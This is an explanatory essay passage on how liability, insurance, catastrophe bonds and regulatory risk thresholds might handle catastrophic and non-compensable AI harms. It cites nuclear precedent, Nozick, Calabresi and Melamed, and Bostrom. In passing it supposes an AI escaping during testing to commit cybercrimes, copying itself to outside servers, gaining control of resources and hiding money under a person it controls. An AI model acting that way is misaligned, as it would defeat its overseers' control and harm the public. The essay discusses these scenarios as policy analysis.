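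The most worrying side effect is secrecy. A developer that would owe $90bn for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it, but other developers need to know about near misses to avoid repeating them. The proposal would need compulsory incident reporting and penalties for concealment large enough to outweigh what a developer would save by hiding a near miss.

### When insurance makes a company safer

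Under compulsory insurance, a company pays for its risk every year rather than only after an accident. Suppose a start-up with $5bn of assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20bn of harm. The expected harm is $20m a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $5m because it can't lose more than its assets. If it must buy $20bn of cover, the annual premium will be about $20m, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit.

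The table shows whether the start-up would buy a safeguard that halves the risk.

| Start-up's position | Saving from the safeguard | Buys it for $2m a year? | Buys it for $4m a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $2.5m | Yes | No |
| Insured, premium follows the risk | $10m | Yes | Yes |
| Insured, premium stays the same | $0 | No | No |

If the insurer notices the safeguard and cuts the premium, the start-up behaves as if it would bear the whole loss. But if the insurer charges $20m regardless, the start-up takes less care than it would with no insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it with deductibles, inspections, safety conditions and the right to refuse claims.

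Trout argues that insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard (a "net regulatory effect") only if two conditions hold. First, companies must already be taking too little care, for a reason that does not affect the insurer as much. For example, a developer in a race may neglect safety to beat its rivals, but an insurer that covers several developers does not care who wins. Second, the insurer's efforts to prevent losses must outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

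Insurers do more to prevent losses among large commercial customers than among consumers, because inspecting thousands of small policyholders costs too much. They also have more reason to prevent large, rare losses, since they cannot safely wait to learn about the risk from claims. Trout expects insurers' efforts to help less when a product harms its buyers, because a company with an unreliable product already loses customers.

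Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether insurance reduces risky behavior. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, while another found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Research on environmental damage found that companies with few assets take less care, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But insurers of company directors often do little to limit misconduct.

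The nuclear industry offers the most relevant precedent. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s had little accident data but expected one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, and later experience showed that this estimate was roughly correct. The most recent government study then available expected one every 20,000 years of operation. Insurers can therefore price some new dangers better than the authorities do. But reactors of the same design run for decades, while AI developers release new models every few months. Trout accepts that this pace is a serious problem and suggests that insurers keep testing models throughout the policy. Even a crude premium helps if it rises with the scale of deployment, because expansion then costs more.

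### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout finds that insurance for frontier AI has considerable potential to reduce one kind of harm, catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and committing several major cybercrimes. The market is unlikely to provide this insurance by itself. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and the developers that most underestimate the danger are the least likely to want cover.

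Trout therefore recommends a narrow law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine errors. The law would also forbid them from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that covers only its parent. A captive keeps the loss within the corporate group and gives no independent insurer a reason to inspect the developer.

Trout favours a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers would pay premiums based on their risk and activity, and the mutual would set standards, inspect its members and fund shared safety research. If developers refused to form one, the government could push insurers into a joint-underwriting company, a pool set up to offer cover that is otherwise unavailable. The American nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer. US law already exempts insurers from many competition rules, although a mutual could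 not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

A mutual with five members would do little to spread a catastrophic loss, because its money would come from the same few companies. If each paid in $4bn, the pool would hold $20bn, or 0.2% of the $10tn loss. Its main value would be in giving developers a reason to check one another's safeguards, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But members could also agree on lenient standards, or on expensive ones that only the largest companies can meet. A government would have to supervise the mutual to prevent either outcome.

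Trout quotes two legal scholars, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce risk. Trout replies that insurers have done so elsewhere, but agrees that the market needs help from policymakers. Trout works for AIUC, one of the companies selling AI insurance, though AIUC did not fund the research.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

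Investors in financial markets have much more money than insurers. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes drawing on that money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond and hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly return. If an AI catastrophe specified in the bond occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damage, and they would lose it.

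The yearly payment would depend partly on the developer's safety record. An independent body would combine audits and model tests into a Catastrophic Risk Index, and developers with worse scores would pay a higher surcharge. Reti and Weil estimate that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that for bearing the risk, on top of the 2% itself, for a total of 10–14% a year.

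One proposal for bonds to cover these losses estimates that five large developers could each pay about $10m a year, or $50m together. If annual payments were 10–14% of the cover, that would support $350m to $500m of cover. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years if regulators required such bonds and investors came to trust them.

The money would be available when victims needed it, because investors pay it in before any accident. But $500m is half of California's $1bn threshold for a catastrophic incident, and 0.005% of a $10tn disaster. The effect on safety would also be small at first. If a developer with $100m of cover improved its score enough to cut its annual rate from 14% to 10%, it would save $4m a year. According to Reti and Weil, these companies spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance.

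It is also difficult to define the catastrophe that triggers a bond's payout. Paying after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, is faster but open to dispute. One reader asked what would happen if the AI kept the money in an account under the name of a person it controlled. A bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a fixed total, but then careful developers would share the cost of failures they didn't cause. Reti and Weil suggest combining methods, for example setting the money aside after a measurable failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

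Investors may be wary of the bonds because an AI disaster would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, so they could lose on both. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would indicate that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It could equally indicate that investors did not know how to price the risk.

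### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a nuclear loss

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers could not cover the worst possible accident and companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a promise of government money. Congress has amended it several times and in 2024 extended it to 2065.

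| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500m |
| Industry pool | Operators of all the country's large reactors | Up to about $166m a reactor, or roughly $16bn in total |
| Anything more | Congress decides after the accident | No fixed amount |

The operators pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than about $25m per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Once the first two layers run out, the operators owe nothing more. Congress has committed to considering how to compensate the remaining victims, but has set aside no money for them.

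Critics call this limit a subsidy because operators don't pay the full cost of the largest accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. An accident that cost $100bn would leave about $84bn above the first two layers. If each reactor had a 1-in-100,000 chance of such an accident every year, the subsidy would be worth $840,000 per reactor per year. It would be worth $84,000 if the chance were 1 in a million, and $8.4m if it were 1 in 10,000. Trout also criticises the Act for charging essentially flat rates. Every large reactor owes the pool the same amount, however safe it is, although private insurers adjust the premium for the primary layer to a plant's engineering.

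Defenders reply that the government would have had to help after a major accident anyway. The Act made the industry commit its own money in advance. The government originally promised to cover losses above the private insurance, but later phased out this promise in favour of the industry pool, partly because of concern about charity hazard. Trout credits the Act with increasing the amount of private insurance, one of its aims.

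Both sides have a point, because they compare the Act with different alternatives. Operators pay less under the Act than they would if they were fully liable and could afford to pay, but victims probably get more than they would from a single bankrupt electricity company.

That defence is weaker for AI, because the largest developers own far more than most electricity companies. Suppose five developers shared a $16bn pool equally, and the law capped each one's liability at its $3.2bn share. The $1tn developer's expected loss from the $10tn disaster would fall from $100m a year to $320,000. Copying the cap would therefore make the judgment-proof problem about 300 times worse. A pool without a cap would avoid this, since victims could still pursue the developer's own assets after the pool had paid.

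### A federal backstop for AI

In September 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress prepare layered federal support for catastrophic AI losses that hit many policyholders at once and that private insurers cannot absorb. Its paper, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, models this support on the Price-Anderson Act and proposes that Congress introduce it in stages.

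CSIS's three other recommendations are meant to improve the private market underneath. NIST would run a database of AI incidents, modelled on the system aviation staff use to report safety problems. State insurance regulators would work with the federal government on AI exclusions before insurers write a second generation of them. Governments would license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI risk. CSIS considers the database the cheapest of the four recommendations and says the others depend on it.

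The main aim of government support is to keep businesses adopting AI. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. It fears that many businesses will not use AI if they cannot insure it. Trout recalls that insurers similarly limited or stopped terrorism cover after losing $32.5bn in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Banks would not lend without this cover, so major construction projects stalled until the government provided support.

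The government charges insurers in the terrorism programme a flat rate, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that this made American insurers less careful than those in comparable countries. An AI backstop with the same pricing would encourage businesses to use more AI without giving anyone a reason to make it safer. CSIS's verification proposal could reduce this problem, but only if the price of cover depended on the verification results.

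CSIS also acknowledges some discomfort with letting insurers set safety standards, since they are unelected and have no duty to weigh the public interest beyond their own losses. It replies that legislation has often been politically impossible or out of date by the time it passed, and gives cybersecurity as its main example. This argument is fair for ordinary business risks but less convincing for a federal backstop, where taxpayers bear the largest losses and Congress has to pass a law anyway.

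Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government charge developers a risk-based fee in advance for disasters that no insurer can cover. In the example, a fee of $900m a year would make the developer face the full $1bn of expected harm. If the safeguard that halved the risk also halved the fee, the developer would save $500m a year in total and would have reason to spend $200m on it. The government could spend the fees on safety research. However, governments have struggled to set accurate premiums even for floods, which are much better understood. If officials put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 when it was really 1 in 10,000, they would charge only $90m, and taxpayers would still bear the other $810m uncompensated.

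## Which AI risks cannot be transferred or compensated

A fee collected in advance can make a developer face the cost of a disaster, but it doesn't repair the damage afterwards. Money can repair the damage only if the loss can be transferred to someone able to pay for it, and if payment would leave the victims no worse off than they were before the disaster.

A harm is compensable only if money can make the victim whole and the developer or insurer has enough of it. Either condition can fail without the other. Suppose a medical chatbot's advice kills a patient and the developer's insurer pays the family $5m. The insurer has taken on the financial loss, but no payment can compensate the patient. Now suppose a software fault destroys $10tn of company assets without injuring anyone. Money would make the owners whole, but no developer or insurer has that much. Both harms are therefore non-compensable,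 although governments might cover much of the $10tn over time.

### Six conditions that can fail separately

A payment makes good a harm only if six conditions hold. Each can fail while the others hold:

- The payer survives the event with enough money. A bankrupt developer can't refund its customers, even if everyone agrees what it owes them.
- Someone can estimate the loss. If a faulty model gave millions of borrowers slightly worse loan terms for years, the bank might be willing to pay but unable to work out who lost how much.
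- Someone can identify a responsible party. Victims of a fraud may know exactly what they lost but not who ran the AI agent that took it.
- The victims survive to receive the money. A pensioner who loses $50,000 to an agent's error may die of something else before the case ends.
- Money can replace what the victims lost. If a faulty face-recognition match sends an innocent person to prison for a year, a judge can free the prisoner, but no payment gives back the year.
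- Someone can reverse the harm. A leaked trade secret never becomes secret again, although money may still cover the loss if the owner would have sold the secret for $5m.

The conditions about the payer, the estimate and the responsible party determine whether the loss can be transferred, and the other three determine whether payment fully compensates the victims. None of them depends on insurance being available, because a rich company or a government can pay for losses that insurers refuse to cover.

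The table applies the test to a severe case of each harm. The last column gives the first condition, reading from left to right, that fails or is seriously in doubt. The ratings are rough judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Harm | Payer survives | Estimable loss | Known responsible party | Victims survive | Money replaces loss | Reversible | First to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
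| Copyright claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Errors by AI agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually | Victims' survival, in fatal cases |
| Cyberattack through one widely used model | Doubtful | Direct damage only | Doubtful | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Payer |
| Engineered pandemic | No | Roughly | Doubtful | Many do not | Not for deaths | Not for deaths | Payer |
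| Entrenched loss of political freedom | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | No | Doubtful | Estimate |
| Loss of human control | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Payer |
| Extinction | No | No | No | No | No | No | All at once |

Copyright claims can be compensated because authors already sell the right to copy their books, so a court can compare a settlement with a licence fee. Most of the support agent's errors can be compensated for a similar reason. But the same kind of product can cause much worse harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* traces the most serious incidents from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025.

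Whether the losses from a cyberattack can be compensated depends on the attack's size. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, and a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A developer worth $1tn might pay the $100bn but not the trillions, and nobody could say exactly which bankruptcies the attack had caused. Uncertainty about which company in a chain of AI suppliers was at fault is easier to deal with. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that insurance can pay victims without settling that question.

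The damage from an engineered pandemic could exceed the assets of developers and insurers, which would leave governments to help the survivors. But when a disaster hits nearly everyone, most taxpayers are also victims, so government payments spread the loss among the victims without transferring it to anyone else.

People disagree most about whether a loss of political freedom can be compensated. Suppose a small group uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove from power. The group has money and everyone knows it is responsible, but no court can put a figure on the loss or make the group pay. *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* (Cooter, 2003) cites the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a society with moderate scarcity should not give up liberty for any amount of wealth. Someone who would happily move to a richer but less free country might disagree. Optimists could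 point out that dictatorships usually end, although the fear is that AI would prevent the usual ways of ending them.

A developer can pay for the damage from some losses of human control, such as when a model copies itself to outside servers and staff shut it down the same day. But if nobody can ever shut the model down, there may be no working courts or banks through which to pay. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defines existential risk to include both extinction and an "unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive." By that definition, a permanent loss of control or political freedom could be an existential catastrophe even if most of its victims survive.

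Extinction meets none of the conditions for transfer or compensation, because no payer, court or victim would remain. Trout considers existential risks obviously uninsurable on the commercial market, but argues that reducing the risk of lesser catastrophes should also reduce existential risk to the extent that the two are correlated. For example, if an insurer makes developers protect their models from theft to avoid a $5bn claim, it also becomes harder for someone to steal a model and use it to cause much greater harm.

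### Why payment does not make every harm permissible

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick examines whether there are grounds to stop people from causing harm if they fully compensate everyone they harm. He counts compensation as full if it leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful act had not happened. A rule that let a company cause any harm on this condition would in practice forbid harms that cannot be compensated, because no company could meet the condition for them.

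Nozick also gives reasons to forbid some harms that money can repair, one of which is the fear they cause. A person who slips, breaks an arm and collects $2,000 may feel lucky. But if a stranger announced that he might break someone's arm next month and would pay $2,000 if he did, many people would spend the month in dread, and those whose arms he never broke would get no compensation. The risk of an AI-assisted epidemic could likewise frighten people who never fall ill and have no claim against anyone.

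Another reason is that full compensation gives all the gains from the exchange to the developer. Suppose a developer could make $1,000 from something that its owner would sell for no less than $600. In a negotiation, the price would fall between those amounts. If the developer can instead take it and pay full compensation, the owner gets exactly $600 and the developer keeps the other $400. The owner is no worse off but has lost the chance to bargain for a share of that $400.

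Legal scholars describe the same choice in terms of rules. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways for the law to protect something a person is entitled to:

| Rule | How someone else may take it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Only by agreeing a price with the holder, who can refuse | Buying a house |
| Liability rule | By paying a value that a court or other public body sets | Damages after a car accident |
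| Inalienability rule | Not at all, even if the holder wants to sell | Selling oneself into slavery |

Accident law mostly uses liability rules because drivers don't know whom they will hit. Under a property rule, they would have to negotiate beforehand with everyone they might injure, and the expense would prevent many worthwhile activities. A thief knows what he wants and who owns it, so he could have made an offer. The law punishes thieves as well as making them pay because otherwise anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by taking things and paying the assessed price.

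Like the driver, a frontier developer doesn't know which people its model might harm, so it can't bargain with them individually. But like the thief, it knows what it is about to do. It knows months ahead that it will release a particular model with a known residual risk, so it can ask a regulator or a legislature for permission.

A liability rule also depends on a price that someone can set and collect. Calabresi and Melamed conclude that where no acceptable price exists, the state must either ignore the cost or forbid the transaction. They were writing mainly about the distress people feel at seeing others sell their freedom or organs, but they add that other costs can be just as hard to value. Their reasoning seems even stronger for a catastrophe that would destroy the courts, because no court would be left to award damages and any protection would have to come beforehand.

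### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In one sense everything that happens is irreversible, so the term needs a careful definition. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two useful meanings. A loss can be irreversible because it destroys something unique, such as a species, and a decision can be irreversible because it removes choices that people may want later. The value of keeping those choices open is called option value.

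Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which nobody can take back afterwards. Publishing would bring $800m of benefits, but there is a 10% chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would cause $5bn of harm. The expected harm is $500m, so publishing appears to be worth a net $300m.

Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model has the ability, and the delay would cost $50m. The developer would publish the weights only if the tests showed that the model lacked the ability. Waiting is then worth $670m (90% of $800m, minus $50m). The developer should wait, even though publishing immediately would do more good than harm on average.

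The answer changes if the developer can reverse its decision. Suppose it offers the model through its own servers, for the same $800m of benefits, and can withdraw it after only $100m of harm if the dangerous ability appears. Assuming a dangerous model brings no benefits before its withdrawal, releasing it now is worth 90% of $800m minus 10% of $100m, or $710m, which is more than waiting is worth.

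*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. It separately supports special precautions against catastrophic worst cases, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the payment as a premium for flexibility while new information comes in.

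The argument for waiting depends on learning something during the delay. If another year of testing would reveal nothing, the developer in the example would lose $50m and face the same choice. Option value also doesn't settle what to do when going ahead and waiting are both irreversible, which is the main difficulty with delaying AI that might save lives.

### What a price on small risks of death means

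People put prices on small risks of death, for example when they decide whether to pay extra for a safer car. Cooter supposes that a reasonable person would spend $100 to reduce the chance of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people did this, together they would spend $1m and prevent one death on average. Economists call this $1m the value of a statistical life.

The figure does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $1m. In another of Cooter's examples, a worker would accept $15,000 for an increase from 1% to 2% in the chance of dying of lung cancer in 20 years. Dividing $15,000 by the extra 1% gives $1.5m, but the worker can't imagine any sum that would compensate for certain death. Cooter concludes that a risk can be compensable even when the loss itself is not. At some point as the probability rises towards certainty, money and risk are no longer comparable.

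Broome (1978) argues in *Trying to Value a Life* that even the price of a small risk is misleading, because people accept it only while they don't know who will die. Suppose a government plans to close the only treatment centre for a rare, fatal disease while some patients are waiting for test results. Before the results arrive, each patient might accept a modest payment for the risk of having the disease, but those who test positive would then refuse any sum. The closure kills the same people either way, so by deciding before the results arrive, the government would only be taking advantage of the patients' ignorance.

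Broome adds that people may ignore a risk as small as 1 in 10 million and ask for no compensation. A country of 50 million people could then kill five of them at random and record no cost. *How to value a person's life* says that the value of a risk is proportional to its probability, but the compensation people ask for is not.

Economists who use these prices reply that people are the best judges of their own interests, so what they would accept for a risk is the right measure of its cost. The economist E. J. Mishan defended this view even where people misjudge the risk. Broome answers that the government already knows someone will die whom no payment could compensate. This is a strong objection to the claim that compensation leaves nobody worse off. Broome accepts that a project that relieves great suffering for millions could be right even if it killed someone, but he argues that compensation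 can't show it to be right.

The value of a statistical life is still useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Cooter proposes that courts use it to set damages, so that a company takes as much care with other people's lives as a reasonable person would. Damages can serve this purpose even though they cannot compensate the dead. A developer that would owe $1m for each death should pay for any safeguard that costs less than $1m per life saved, provided it expects to be able to pay the damages.

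The amount one person would accept for a small risk of death is also a poor guide to the cost of a risk of extinction. Suppose 8 billion people each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year because of AI. About 800,000 would die, and the survivors could raise their children and spend any compensation. A 1-in-10,000 chance of human extinction gives each person the same chance of dying and the same 800,000 expected deaths overall. At $100 a person, both risks would cost $800bn. But a person who accepts $100 for a private risk assumes that family, friends and country will carry on, and extinction would end them too.

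For deaths, Nozick's next-best idea was to pay everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not it harms them. Here that would mean paying the $800bn every year, far more than any company's annual profit. Some people might also refuse any payment. Cooter suggests that no amount of money may be enough to justify even a very low risk of a war that destroys humanity.

Earlier attempts to price extinction gave very different answers. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), on legal attempts to stop a particle accelerator that some feared might destroy the planet, describes how the American judge Richard Posner valued each life at $50,000, reasoning that people ask for disproportionately little compensation to accept tiny risks. *The Black Hole Case* objects that a life does not become less valuable because the danger to it is less likely, and uses $5m instead. With 8 billion people, Posner's figure gives $400tn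 and the alternative gives $40,000tn, more than 300 times the world's annual output. Such calculations can help show whether an experiment is worth the risk, but they cannot be used to set compensation because nobody could pay either amount.

Asking what people would give up to prevent extinction avoids part of this problem, because they are still alive to pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who acts in everyone's interest and would give up at least 70% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction from AI. For someone who consumes $30,000 a year, that is at least $21,000. At $1m per statistical life, removing a 10% risk would be worth only $100,000 in total, less than five years of those payments. Part of the gap arises because the model assumes survivors would enjoy a very prosperous future, so the 70% depends heavily on how good advanced AI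 would be if it went well.

### Who agreed to the risk

When a company accepts a residual risk, it decides for people who have not agreed to that risk. An investor in Anthropic, by contrast, could read the risks in its prospectus before deciding whether to buy shares, and could expect a return. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus covers the harm AI could do to shareholders but not to everyone else.

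Chakravorti helped compile a register of 103 AI risks, based on investigations, court proceedings and other reports. The harms fell on people "mostly without consent or return". Those affected include people in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic content. Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic publish a second document, a public risk statement. This would tell people about the risks but would not give them a way to refuse them.

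One objection to requiring everyone's consent is that societies routinely impose risks without it. Drivers and airlines endanger strangers, and would have to stop if they needed everyone's consent. Unanimous consent can fail even when everyone would gain. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, a town wants to buy land from 1,000 owners for a park. The land is worth $8m to the owners and $10m to the town, so a price of $9m would benefit everyone. But if enough owners hold out for a larger share, the total price rises above $10m and the town builds no park. If 8 billion people could each veto an AI model, someone would certainly refuse.

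According to Nozick, the legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that shared risks can be fair because people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death in exchange for the freedom to do the same. Drivers, for example, endanger one another about equally. Nozick saw that some unfairness remains, since a child who dies in an accident never got to use that freedom.

Fried's argument applies much less well to frontier AI. A few companies expose billions of people to a risk that those people cannot impose in return, and a risk of extinction is not a normal risk. The benefits of AI could reach nearly everyone, which makes the exchange fairer, but the companies don't promise those benefits to the people at risk. Nozick also asks whether people living near a factory must compensate its owner if they forbid a very risky but efficient process, and answers "Surely not". By the same reasoning,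 the public would not owe a developer its lost profits if it forbade a dangerous release.

The reply therefore shows that everyone's consent isn't required, but not that the developer should decide. Society allows trains and mines because it judges them valuable enough to justify their dangers, and someone must have the authority to make that judgement for everyone. An elected legislature has a better claim to that authority than a chief executive does. But people in Nairobi would face the same pandemic, and a vote in Washington doesn't mean they have consented. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes that large risks often extend far beyond the countries and companies that could prevent them, which gives each an incentive to leave prevention to others.

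### Lives lost to delay

Delaying AI could also cause deaths that nobody can compensate. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, some of these people would die because it came too late. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

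Bostrom's simplest model considers only people alive now and a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has 40 years left. A successful launch would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

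(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If a successful launch extended average life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would fall to about 33%. More realistic versions of the model allow a delay while researchers make AI safer. In these versions, launching immediately is usually best when the initial risk is low. When the risk is higher, the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow.

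The 97% figure holds only if average life expectancy is all that matters. At a risk of 96%, the average rises from 40 years to 56, yet everyone would almost certainly die on the day of the launch. The average also hides conflicts between people's interests. If a successful launch gave everyone 20 extra years, someone with five years left would gain on average at any risk below 80%, while a child with 70 years left would gain only below 22%. The comparison with surgery fails because a surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, while a launch would also endanger everyone who would refuse.

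Counting future generations reverses the result. Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian maximizing total wellbeing, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that other important factors would affect which timeline was best overall.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people alive now also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting longer, but noted that concern for ageing parents favours speed. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

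Bostrom is right that some people would die because of a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay, although an earlier launch would not have saved all of them. Death is as irreversible for them as extinction would be. But the survivors could still launch after the delay, whereas launching a fatal system would leave nobody to make a later decision.

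## How acceptance thresholds should change when harm cannot be compensated

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and airliners can kill people, and money cannot compensate those who die. Governments let them operate, but regulators limit how likely such deaths may be. Those limits are the closest precedent for an acceptance threshold on AI risk.

### What Britain's safety regulator tolerates

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, divides risks into three regions.

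| Region | One person's risk of death a year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain good practice, and usually nothing more |

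The limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers because someone else imposes the risk on the public. For comparison, a person's risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. HSE treats the figures as guidelines and allows exceptions to the top limit for "exceptional reasons". It also says the upper limits rarely matter in practice, since even in farming, forestry and related work, about 1 worker in 13,000 died on the job in 1999–2000.

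In the tolerable region, an operator must adopt a safeguard unless it would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now-withdrawn advice to its inspectors, valued preventing one death at about £1.65m in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that "grossly" could mean up to ten times the benefit. On those figures, an operator whose risk is near the unacceptable limit might have to spend up to £16.5m to prevent one expected death, but one near the bottom of the region only about £1.65m.

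HSE does not decide every case by weighing costs against benefits alone. That method puts no upper bound on risk, and HSE believes society rejects some risks because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

Other regulators use similar limits but measure them differently. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear guidance under which a risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They also cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century.

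### Lower limits for larger disasters

A limit on each person's risk does not account for how many people could die together. If 1,000 neighbours of a plant each face a 1-in-a-million risk of death, that risk could come from accidents that would each kill one person or from an explosion that would kill them all. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of a single event with many deaths.

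Regulators show societal risk on an F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N). HSE gives one point on such a curve. It considers the risk from a single major industrial activity intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are expected more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a political decision about a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to nearby residents, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

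Extending that point to larger death tolls requires deciding how quickly the frequency limit should fall as deaths rise. Under HSE's guidance for inspectors, the limit fell in inverse proportion to deaths, so ten times as many deaths meant a tenth of the frequency. Dutch nuclear regulators reduce it by the square of the increase in deaths, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They allow 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

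A disaster that killed a million people would kill 20,000 times as many as the 50 in HSE's criterion. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it is 1 in 5,000 divided by 20,000, or 1 in 100 million a year. If it falls with the square of the number of deaths, the divisor is 20,000 × 20,000, or 400 million, and the limit is 1 in 2 trillion a year.

| Deaths | Limit falls in proportion to deaths | Limit falls with the square of deaths |
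|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion (5 in 10 trillion) |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 130 quintillion |

These figures are not British policy on AI. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a dam burst or a stadium crush. Regulators also disagree about much smaller accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the frequency they accept ranges from 1 in a million a year for moving dangerous goods in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations.

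### Whether deaths count for more when they happen together

The choice between the two columns is a value judgement. Under the proportional limit, a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of 50 deaths and a 1 in 100 million annual chance of a million deaths both come to an expected 0.01 deaths a year, so a death counts equally in either disaster. Under the squared limit, an expected death in the million-death disaster counts 20,000 times as much as one in the 50-death disaster.

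One argument for giving large accidents extra weight is that a very large disaster can overwhelm the hospitals, courts and governments that would otherwise help the survivors, and bankrupt whoever was supposed to pay. The argument against is that a victim of a large disaster loses no more than a victim of a small one. Suppose a regulator could spend $100m to prevent either ten expected deaths in ordinary accidents or one in a catastrophe. If it were averse enough to large accidents, it would prevent the catastrophe, and nine more people would die on average. HSE noted in its guidance that research had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

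The proportional limit seems right for disasters a society can recover from, because the main loss is the deaths. But extinction also prevents future generations from existing. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) tried to work out an acceptable risk of extinction after some people feared that a particle collider in New York State might destroy the Earth.

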